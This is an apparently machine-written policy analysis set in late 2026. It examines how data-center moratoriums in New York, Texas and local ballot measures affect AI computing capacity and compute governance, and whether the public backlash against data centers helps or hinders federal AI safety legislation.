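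These victories are weak evidence that data centers decided the election. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so Democrats could expect to gain this year whatever they said about AI. Voters named the cost of living as a top issue in exit polls, but that covers groceries, gasoline, rent and mortgages as well as electricity. Ohio voters did have a concrete reason to think of data centers. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis estimated that higher capacity prices added about $16 a month to the average household bill there.

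By November many candidates also agreed with their opponents about data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost to El-Sayed, had backed a one-year moratorium in August, and Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost to Acton, had also proposed a moratorium. If both candidates want to stop construction, the issue gives a voter who hates data centers little reason to prefer either one. In Florida, Byron Donalds, a Republican who proposed restrictions, won the governor's race.

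Voters had a clearer choice on data centers in Ohio's Senate race. Jon Husted had worked on data center deals as lieutenant governor, and the election forecaster Logan Phillips said Husted had attended almost every ribbon cutting in the state. But his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years and lost narrowly in 2024, when Trump carried the state easily. A modest national swing toward Democrats could have returned Brown to the Senate even if data centers had not been an issue.

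A stronger test would compare the swing in places where data centers had arrived or power bills had jumped with the swing in similar places where neither had happened. It would need to separate the effect of data centers from that of power bills, because a county can have high bills and no data centers. No such study of the 2026 results seems to have appeared yet.

People who oppose data centers do not necessarily choose a candidate on that issue. In February, Climate Power's polling ranked AI 30th out of 40 issues by importance, although it was rising faster than any other. The candidates' behavior is better evidence of political pressure than their margins of victory. Rogers and Ramaswamy had strong reasons to stay close to a president who supports data centers, but they still decided it was safer to call for a halt.

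Votes on data centers are more direct evidence of what people want than candidate elections, where party and record also influence voters. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban them. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found that about three-quarters of the places holding such votes had backed Trump in 2024.

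## Limits on new data centers and what they do to AI computing power

The November votes on data centers were part of a wider effort to slow construction. New York's governor froze some permits in July, the Texas grid operator stopped switching on large new sites in August, and more than a hundred local governments in Ohio alone have adopted pauses. These rules regulate land, permits and electricity, so how much they affect AI depends on what developers do when they can't build where they had planned.

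### New York's permit freeze

Executive Order No. 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. These are discretionary permits, which officials may refuse, for matters such as wetlands, air pollution and stormwater, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order is therefore narrower than the phrase "statewide moratorium" suggests, though it covers expansions as well as new sites. Developers can't avoid the freeze by splitting a campus into smaller buildings, because the order counts facilities on adjoining sites as one data center, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

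Applications that the department had already declared complete can proceed. So can data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. MeriTalk SLG reports that this exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that share an AI computing center. The order does not cover local permits, so a large data center that needs only a town's approval could go ahead. There are probably few of these, because a site that size usually has enough backup diesel generators to need a state air permit.

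Hochul's office announced a pause of up to a year, but the order has no end date. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a study of data centers' environmental effects, and that study has no deadline. The department does have a deadline of February 12, 2027, to publish proposals for connecting large customers to the grid.

In June the legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a one-year pause on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul's order came out of talks with legislators about that bill. A statute would have been easier to defend in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several open legal questions about the order, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing without the legislature and whether developers who have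 already invested heavily have a right to continue. In July the firm was unsure whether anyone would sue.

New York has few data centers, as Izaguirre (2026) notes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. But by May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new ones, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

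### Texas's pause on grid connections

Texas already has a great deal of data center capacity and had been trying to attract more. On August 3 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told state regulators to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection before letting any proceed. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, announced a pause the same day in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). "Batch Zero" is ERCOT's name for a one-time study of how the waiting projects would affect the grid.

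According to a presentation by ERCOT (2026), the operator has stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more their final approval to start drawing power. Seventeen sites due to start by the end of 2026 had finished every other step, and their combined demand would reach 6,608 megawatts within five years. Data centers between 25 and 75 megawatts, factories and other large customers can still connect. Linklaters notes that the directive does not affect data centers that are already running.

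Abbott's letter gave no end date either. ERCOT plans to file its findings on December 10, a week before the state's utility commission meets, and connections can't resume until the audit is finished, according to Utility Dive. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) argues that the directive is not a moratorium on data center development. Developers can indeed keep building and ordering equipment, but a finished data center can't do much without power. The commission has also let ERCOT continue processing applications during the audit, Pillsbury reports.

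No challenge to the pause seems to have reached the courts. Developers initially said they were willing to comply, according to Warner and Thornton (2026). Disputes between developers and their lenders or contractors over who pays for the delay may be more likely. Troutman (2026) advises companies to check what their contracts say about changes in the law.

Many of the projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid will probably never be built. ERCOT is tracking more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times its grid's record demand, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Developers often apply in several places but build in only one. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that applicants must submit, it found only about 18 percent acceptable at first. An audit that removes the weakest applications could speed up the serious ones and help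 planners better forecast how many power lines the state needs.

### The local ballot measures

Counts of the November votes differ mainly because some count ballot questions and others count jurisdictions. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, found 41 local questions in 38 jurisdictions across ten states, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). Voters sided against data centers on 40 of them. Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for the difference between the two totals. It held four referendums on rezoning four pieces of land for one project, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). Excluding the one jurisdiction where opponents lost leaves 37, which fits the headline of Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

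*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the whole year up to November 13 and reports that voters went against data centers on 46 of the 47 measures. Without Wilmington's three extra questions, the count would be 44 places, if no other place voted more than once. This may be the source of the "at least 44 municipalities" in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), although that article is about Election Day.

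People who track these limits also have to decide which measures to include. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors site, but the measure's summary doesn't mention data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules written to stop a data center, which requires judging the motives behind them.

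Not all of the 40 results were bans. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that nine of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list for the year, as of September, were advisory, meaning that officials can ignore the result. Among the binding measures in Ohio, those in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centers outright, while those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In the Ohio village of Perry, 87 percent of voters approved a rule requiring developers who want tax breaks to offer financial guarantees. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

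Bans often don't stop projects that are already under way. Trenton, Ohio, passed a ban by 80 percent to 20, and its organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. Rogelberg reports that it probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Ashville voted to block a campus that was already being built. A developer who has permits and has spent money on them has a stronger legal claim than one with only a plan, so Ashville's vote may be among the hardest to enforce.

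A ban in a city charter normally lasts until voters change it, while moratoriums that councils pass are shorter. In November, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027, and will not accept rezoning or building applications for data centers before then, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day pause on data centers of 2,500 square feet or more, about the size of a large house. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote a week later on a permanent limit of 25 megawatts.

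Business groups have challenged some of these votes. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66 percent to 34 to require public votes on large tax districts. Business groups had sued over the referendum, and a judge let it go ahead but warned that the result could be invalid, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide pause that would have lasted until November 2027, MultiState reports.

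### What happens to blocked projects

The projects that local voters blocked are a small part of the data center boom. The Wilmington project would have cost $6 billion, and Amazon's planned site in Sunbury, whose fate is unclear, about $2 billion. Together they equal 1 percent of what the five largest builders are spending in 2026 alone. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the blocked projects, and a month is too short to tell whether they were canceled or moved elsewhere.

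The limits have mostly caused delay so far, and Texas accounts for most of it. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, which would add only around 1 percent to the tens of billions of dollars that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs with its chips. The 49.8 gigawatts is also more than seven times the capacity of the 17 sites that were ready to start. Much of the rest is presumably years from completion, so a few months' wait for a decision may not change when it opens.

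A company with chips already on site loses more, because a wait from early August to mid-December uses up 6 percent of a server's six-year life. If the company has another building with power, it would do better to install the chips there.

Whether a blocked site reduces total AI computing therefore depends on which is scarcer, chips or powered buildings. Suppose factories deliver a million AI chips in a year and powered buildings can hold 1.2 million. Blocking sites for 100,000 chips then changes only where the chips go. If powered buildings can hold only 900,000, the same decision cuts the number running to 800,000 until another site opens. Gioino expects something like the first outcome, with projects moving to more welcoming communities and little net effect. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that successful ballot measures could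 have substantial effects on AI capacity.

There is evidence for both. In October, the four biggest spenders planned to spend more in 2026 than they had planned in January, even though New York and Texas had acted in between. But Microsoft trimmed its plan because of late deliveries, which suggests that at least one company is short of powered buildings. In either case, a few local bans can't change the national total much, though a long pause in Texas could, because so many of the alternatives are there.

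Moving a project may also do little for household bills. PJM's capacity auction covers all of Ohio, so a data center that leaves Sunbury for another Ohio township still adds to the demand that sets the region's price. Sunbury's residents avoid the noise and the buildings but still pay that price. Moving the project to a state outside PJM would help them but could raise bills for electricity customers there.

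Some developers will try to generate their own power instead of connecting to the grid. The Texas pause applies to grid connections, so a site with its own gas plant and no connection doesn't need ERCOT's approval to start. New York's freeze is harder to avoid this way because a gas plant needs an air permit. Limits on a data center's total electricity use, like the one in Mandan, appear to apply wherever the power comes from. Private power projects also face delays, like the one to Oracle's gas pipeline in New Mexico. Other customers still bear some of the costs because the site competes with utilities for gas and turbines.

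Developers can also move projects abroad, particularly for training, which doesn't need to be near users. But American rules restrict where companies can send the most advanced chips, and power may be just as scarce in the new country. There appears to be no reliable count of projects that have left the United States because of local opposition.

### Ireland's limits since 2021

Ireland has restricted data center connections for five years, long enough to see how developers react. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided against an outright ban and told the grid companies to judge each application by whether the site was in an area short of capacity, whether the data center would provide its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its electricity use on request. The grid around Dublin was already under strain, and EirGrid, the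 national operator, indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers there before 2028.

Data centers' electricity use in Ireland kept growing, mainly because companies continued to add servers at sites where they had signed connection contracts before the rules changed. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers' consumption rose from about 4,000 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7,000 in 2024, or from 14 to 22 percent of the country's metered electricity. Annual growth slowed from about 30 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, as one would expect if the old contracts were gradually running out. Higher energy prices in those years could also have contributed to the slowdown.

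Several developers sought gas connections to run their own generators instead of relying on the grid. In 2022 the government objected that off-grid sites running mainly on fossil fuels would conflict with national policy. In 2024 South Dublin's council refused permission for a new Google data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity for it. It is hard to say how many projects went to other countries instead, since companies seldom announce where they decided not to build.

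In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new data centers again, with conditions. A large new data center must provide generation or storage that matches its full demand. It must also cover at least 80 percent of its yearly use with additional Irish renewable power, after a transition of up to six years.

If American pauses work as Ireland's did, they will have little effect on computing power in the first year or two, because projects that already have approval will continue. The effect would come once those projects are finished. New York's freeze may end before then, and the Texas pause almost certainly will. The permanent local bans will last long enough, but each covers only one town, and a developer can move to another town much more easily than it can leave Ireland. Ireland's grid is also small, with a few dozen data centers making up a fifth of demand, so its regulator had more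 leverage than any county board.

### What compute governance requires

Supporters of compute governance favor regulating AI through chips because only a few companies make advanced chips, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. A regulator would need to know who controls large numbers of chips and how they are using them.

Rules aimed at the largest AI projects need a threshold that leaves ordinary computing alone. Existing laws base it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's law on frontier models, the most capable ones, sets its threshold at 10^26.

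Under both laws, the duty to report falls mainly on the company that develops the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would also have covered hardware, by requiring owners of very large computing clusters, those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Finally, a regulator needs to check the reports. It could compare them with chip makers' sales records, cloud companies' accounts, electricity use and inspections of the buildings. None of these is enough alone. Sales records show who bought the chips but not how the chips are used, and a cloud company may know how many chips a customer rents without knowing whether the customer is training a model or answering users' questions.

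The new limits on data centers supply almost none of this. The Texas audit collects information on ownership, tax incentives, water, cooling and power supply, according to Linklaters. ERCOT's list of documents for large sites adds land deeds, building contracts and backup generation, but nothing about the number of AI chips or what they will be used for. New York's order applies equally to a 50-megawatt building that stores video and one that trains a frontier model. Only its exemptions depend on what the computers are for, and they would spare a large AI training run at a university.

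Existing sites matter even more, because the most advanced models today come from data centers that already have permits and connections, and none of the main state limits applies to them. Their owners can also increase computing power without using more electricity by replacing old chips with better ones.

### From megawatts to chips

A site's power capacity gives a rough idea of how many AI chips it could hold:

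number of chips = site power ÷ (overhead × power per chip)

Overhead is the electricity for cooling and other equipment. A reasonable figure for a modern site is 1.25, meaning that for every 1.25 megawatts the site draws, 1 megawatt reaches the computers. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation needs about 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and network. A 50-megawatt site could then hold

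50,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.25 × 2 kilowatts) = 20,000 chips

Each of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that rate, or 10^15. So 20,000 chips do 2 × 10^19 operations per second and take 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The same sum for the other limits gives these results:

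| Limit | Megawatts | AI chips | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York legislature's bill | 20 | 8,000 | 145 |
| Ohio city limits | 25 | 10,000 | 116 |
| New York executive order | 50 | 20,000 | 58 |
| Texas pause | 75 | 30,000 | 39 |

A site just small enough to be legal in Sunbury could therefore train, in about four months, a model that falls under California's law. Leading developers train on far bigger clusters, so one is unlikely to choose Sunbury for its best model. But a data center below a megawatt limit may still be large enough to matter for AI policy, and a much bigger site may contain no AI chips at all.

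These numbers are accurate to within about a factor of two. Newer chips draw more power, so a site can run fewer of them, but each does more computation. A 50-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's older H100 chips, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each and do about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, holds 28,600 of them. Replacing them all with 20,000 Blackwell chips would raise the site's computing power by 75 percent without a new grid connection.

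By the same formula, the 17 sites that Texas has delayed, which total 6,608 megawatts, could hold 2.6 million AI chips. But they will take up to five years to reach full demand, and some may be cryptocurrency mines. If they would have reached a fifth of that demand in their first months, the pause has kept about 530,000 chips out of use for four and a half months. At the pace its chief executive described, Amazon installs that many in three months, though some of its chips are less powerful. The delay is large for the companies involved but modest relative to the whole build-out.

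### Permits and connections as a lever

Some of these rules could still be useful for overseeing AI, because a large data center is hard to hide and needs permission before it can run. ERCOT's audit shows how much an official can learn at that point. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that the operator is questioning hundreds of projects, including many too small for the pause itself. Large sites must confirm who will use the power, and if the developer isn't the user, ERCOT can ask to see a binding contract with the company that is. It can also inspect some sites. Large projects that don't respond or fail the checks lose their place in the Batch Zero study.

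Disclosure, inspection and a penalty for not reporting are much of what compute governance needs. A state could also ask how many chips a data center has, what type they are, and whether the operator expects to train models above a certain size. It could make continued reporting a condition of the grid connection. Ireland's regulator has shown that developers will accept demanding energy conditions if they can't connect to the grid otherwise. Texas law already requires data centers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and cut their power use at certain times, as Troutman notes, so conditional connections are familiar there.

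A megawatt threshold also works better for a reporting requirement than for a construction ban. By the estimates above, a site below 25 megawatts would need about four months or more to reach 10^26 operations, so a register of every site above that size would include nearly all the places where a company could train a frontier model quickly. It would also include many sites that store video or mine cryptocurrency. Those businesses could fill in a questionnaire in an afternoon, but a ban would prevent them from building.

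Utility regulators would face serious obstacles in collecting information about AI models from data centers. Their authority covers the reliability and price of electricity, and a court might not let them demand this information without a new law. They also have few people who could judge the answers. Many data centers belong to landlords, who may know a tenant's power use but not what its computers are doing. Officials have the most influence just before a site opens, but a tenant can replace every chip in the building two years later, so a single questionnaire would soon be out of date.

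States would also compete with one another. A developer that does not want to answer New York's questions can build in Ohio instead. A condition that applied only to new sites would also favor companies that already have large ones. National reporting rules would avoid much of this, and they could cover existing clusters. They would be much milder than the bills in Congress that would halt advanced AI development itself.

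The backlash could make it harder for regulators to find frontier AI computing by tracking data centers' grid connections. If a city allows data centers below 25 megawatts and forbids larger ones, a developer has a reason to split a cluster among several towns and link the sites with fiber. Training across separate sites is more difficult, but large companies have the engineers to do it. Developers could also build off-grid, which avoids the connection process, or abroad, where American permitting doesn't apply.

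## Whether public anger makes room for AI safety law

The new limits on data centers barely address what AI models can do or how developers test them. Regulating those would require separate laws. People who want such laws disagree about whether anger over data centers will help pass them, distract from them, or provoke the industry into fighting harder.

### The hope for a coalition

Experts have called for AI safety law for years, but few voters have cared enough to punish a politician over it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, thinks the midterms changed that. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she cites the local votes against data centers and exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. She argues that candidates who promised rules on AI won, and that Democrats now have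 the majorities to write them.

Trahan would start with the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models that she introduced this summer with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She is now making it stricter. The revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses. It would also let the government pause a model if its developer had not done enough to prevent a catastrophe. Trahan says she once thought strong safety and transparency rules were the most she could hope for from a Republican Congress, and she now treats them as a minimum.

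David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that warns about AI's risks, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want to pause AI development itself. He quotes Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House, who posted the day after the election that her party's agenda "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

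Ansari's post mentions neither electricity nor data centers. She read an election in which the cost of living was a top issue as a mandate on AI, which is how the coalition is supposed to work. But the post shows only what one member of Congress wants, not what the voters meant. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that utility costs and noise also drive the backlash.

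Elissa Slotkin is a better example, because she took a new position after the election. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that on December 6 the Michigan senator first called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centers and on sales of powerful chips to China. Her state had just elected a senator who campaigned against data centers. But she cited national security as her reason, so it is only a guess that anger over power bills prompted her.

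### The fear that safety drops off the agenda

Andy Masley, a blogger known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use, also worries about the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks the backlash is neutral for safety at best, and possibly harmful.

Masley argues that public attention is scarce. Voters don't think much about AI, so they may be satisfied once a politician has done something about it, such as passing a data center moratorium. The politician gets the credit, and a later bill to regulate frontier models may look unnecessary. Worse, voters may see the moratorium as the tougher policy, even though it doesn't restrict the most dangerous models. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.

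Officials may be able to satisfy voters who complain about power bills by lowering those bills, without imposing a moratorium. November's winners could keep their promises on rates, tax breaks and construction and still pass no rules on AI models.

Masley is unsure of his view. He says it could be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium combined with export controls strict enough to keep China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. Slotkin has now proposed something close to this combination.

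Public anger can also fail to produce effective law. In *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026), Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls that Congress spent about four years from 2018 attacking social media companies. It held hearings and produced a 450-page antitrust report, but the only result was a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced. Newton partly blames the lack of agreement on what "safe" social media would be. He sees the same problem now, with a strong mandate against data centers but no common goal for AI.

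### The threat of an industry counterattack

The Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, expects money to shape whatever Congress does. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it reports that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, copying the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily for several years to hold off regulation. The center believes money on this scale can determine who is able to run a serious campaign and, later, whether the winner supports a bill that donors dislike.

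Public anger could give the donors more reason to spend. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned US data center expansion.

The industry also has allies. Building-trades unions want the construction work. President Trump said communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. He also opposes slowing AI development because that might give China an advantage.

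The AI industry's political campaign began before most of the backlash. Its first big political fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, and Republicans in Congress had tried to override state AI laws a few months earlier. Both efforts were responses to the prospect of AI regulation rather than to anger over data centers, though that anger may have intensified the fight.

The unions' interests also differ from the companies'. Electricians lose work if a state stops construction, but not if a developer has to test its models. The building trades therefore have little reason to object to a safety bill on its own. Adding a halt to construction, as Slotkin's proposal does, brings in new supporters but also gives the trades a strong reason to object.

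### Do opponents of data centers care about AI safety?

Most of them probably do, if a pollster asks. About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an October poll. In Gallup's March survey, 71 percent opposed a data center in their area. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share of adults in both would be

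80 + 71 − 100 = 51 percent

That is 72 percent of the people who oppose a local data center. The figure is rough because the two polls used different samples and came out seven months apart. It also doesn't show that one opinion leads to the other. If the two opinions were unrelated, 80 percent of both opponents and supporters of a local data center would want human control of AI.

Respondents can easily call many things important. In the same poll, about as many people said it was important to protect workers, and majorities said the same of the environment and economic growth. Open-ended questions are a harder test because respondents have to raise the issue themselves. Masley notes that very few people in a Heatmap poll gave a reason related to AI safety for opposing data centers, and few opponents in Gallup's April survey mentioned AI itself.

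As Trahan describes them, the exit polls she cites group AI with data centers, so they don't distinguish fear of AI from dislike of data centers. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy and expects strong legislation to follow the election, doesn't think AI decided many votes outside certain local races. Krueger cites other evidence, including a poll in which 70 percent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause until Congress acts, but supporting a pause in a survey doesn't mean choosing a candidate because of it.

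Legislators who support a safety bill therefore run little risk with people who oppose data centers. They probably also run little risk if they ignore safety and lower electricity costs, which is what Masley fears.

Slightly fewer than half of adults in the poll called competing with China highly important, so the argument about China may work better on officials than on the public. Trahan says events have debunked that argument, because California has had a frontier AI law since January and is still home to many of the leading companies. This is weak evidence, because eleven months is a short time and a company can stay in California while its lead over Chinese rivals shrinks.

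### Do the same legislators sponsor both kinds of law?

Some politicians have acted on both data centers and AI safety. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored a bill to protect household electricity rates from data centers and another to make the government evaluate advanced AI systems. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, in December 2025 and froze data center permits seven months later.

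Many other lawmakers have worked on either AI safety or data centers, but not both. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the ideas that Democrats put forward before the election. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a House bill for a federal standards agency and an emergency switch that would let the government shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. As Hashim and Irwin describe them, these plans deal with models and leave out electricity bills. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the sponsors of safety bills with the sponsors of data center bills.

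No enacted law appears to address both AI safety and public complaints about data centers. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, and the Illinois law is the first to require annual independent safety audits. None of these laws covers where data centers are built or who pays for their power. New York's permit freeze and the Texas audit deal with data centers but don't regulate frontier developers.

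The dates fit poorly with both the coalition and the displacement arguments. California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, before data centers had become a national campaign issue, so a state could pass such a law without the backlash. New York's freeze on data centers has not ended the state's interest in AI safety, since Trahan reports that Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act. But New York already had a safety law when it acted on data centers, so a state that starts with a moratorium would be a better test of displacement.

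The governor's race in Texas gives Masley's argument mixed support. Greg Abbott, despite his pause on grid connections, lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted an immediate moratorium. If voters had wanted only some action on data centers, the pause might have been enough. But Hinojosa's tougher position still concerned data centers rather than AI safety. The national swing also contributed to the result, so the race is weak evidence on both points.

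### Two bills that had support in both parties

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from punishing workers who report AI dangers. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version.

The AI whistleblower bill addresses a gap in existing law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks AI researchers worry about aren't illegal yet. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also want Congress to broaden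 the current proposals.

The AI LEAD Act would let people sue in federal court over harmful AI products. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, soon after parents told senators about chatbots harming their children. The bill is only partly aimed at preventing catastrophes, because most lawsuits would probably be about harm to individual users. But a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its products more carefully.

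In mid-November Gioino still listed the whistleblower bill and the LEAD Act among bills waiting for Congress to act. The whistleblower bill had been pending for about 18 months and the LEAD Act for almost 14. Opposition to data centers became a majority view over that time, but neither bill has become law. Both also respond to complaints other than data centers. The whistleblower bill addresses secrecy inside AI companies, and the LEAD Act addresses injuries to users.

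AI safety bills had a lot of competition. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The Senate's usual fast track requires unanimous consent, so one senator can block it even if most might support the bill.

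When this Congress ends on January 3, every unfinished bill dies, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, so the LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate. Grassley and Hawley remain but will be in the minority. The new Democratic leaders can bring either bill to a vote, which makes 2027 a fairer test of the coalition than the past year and a half.

### What the campaign money achieved

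Most of the AI industry's election money went through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president and investors. Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation than Leading the Future does, has taken money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure includes donations from both sides, so not all of that money opposes safety law.

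*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million (42 percent) went into one race, for or against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a New York state legislator and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June. Because both networks spent money on the race, it is hard to say whether the industry's share decided the result. But a legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law may notice that Bores attracted millions of dollars in hostile advertising and lost.

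The networks were much less visible in the general election. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its one competitive race was in South Carolina, where its candidate lost. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though a rival could be expected to say so.

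*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won anyway. Crypto groups had claimed credit for his 2024 defeat. The race suggests that even a very large sum may not overcome a strong candidate and a national swing, and other industries may now find it harder to frighten members of Congress with the threat of similar spending.

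The money also did little to persuade voters about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A group that buys both ads is seeking allies in both parties, which it can do even if the public dislikes AI. If the strategy works, the effect will show up in how lawmakers vote on bills, not in election results.

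### Attempts to override state AI laws

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Preemption is the most direct way for opponents of state safety rules to remove them, and they have tried it several times.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their main budget bill. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House then tried to add a similar ban to a defense bill, Trahan writes, and when that failed it ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws.

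That order, from December 2025, also called for a draft federal law to override state AI rules, except those on data center infrastructure. This matters for the displacement argument because, if Congress passed such a law, a state could still decide where data centers go and how much they pay for power, but it could lose its rules on AI models.

Later proposals have offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats considered the later bill unacceptable because it overrode state laws. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, said there would be no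 national agreement without an override.

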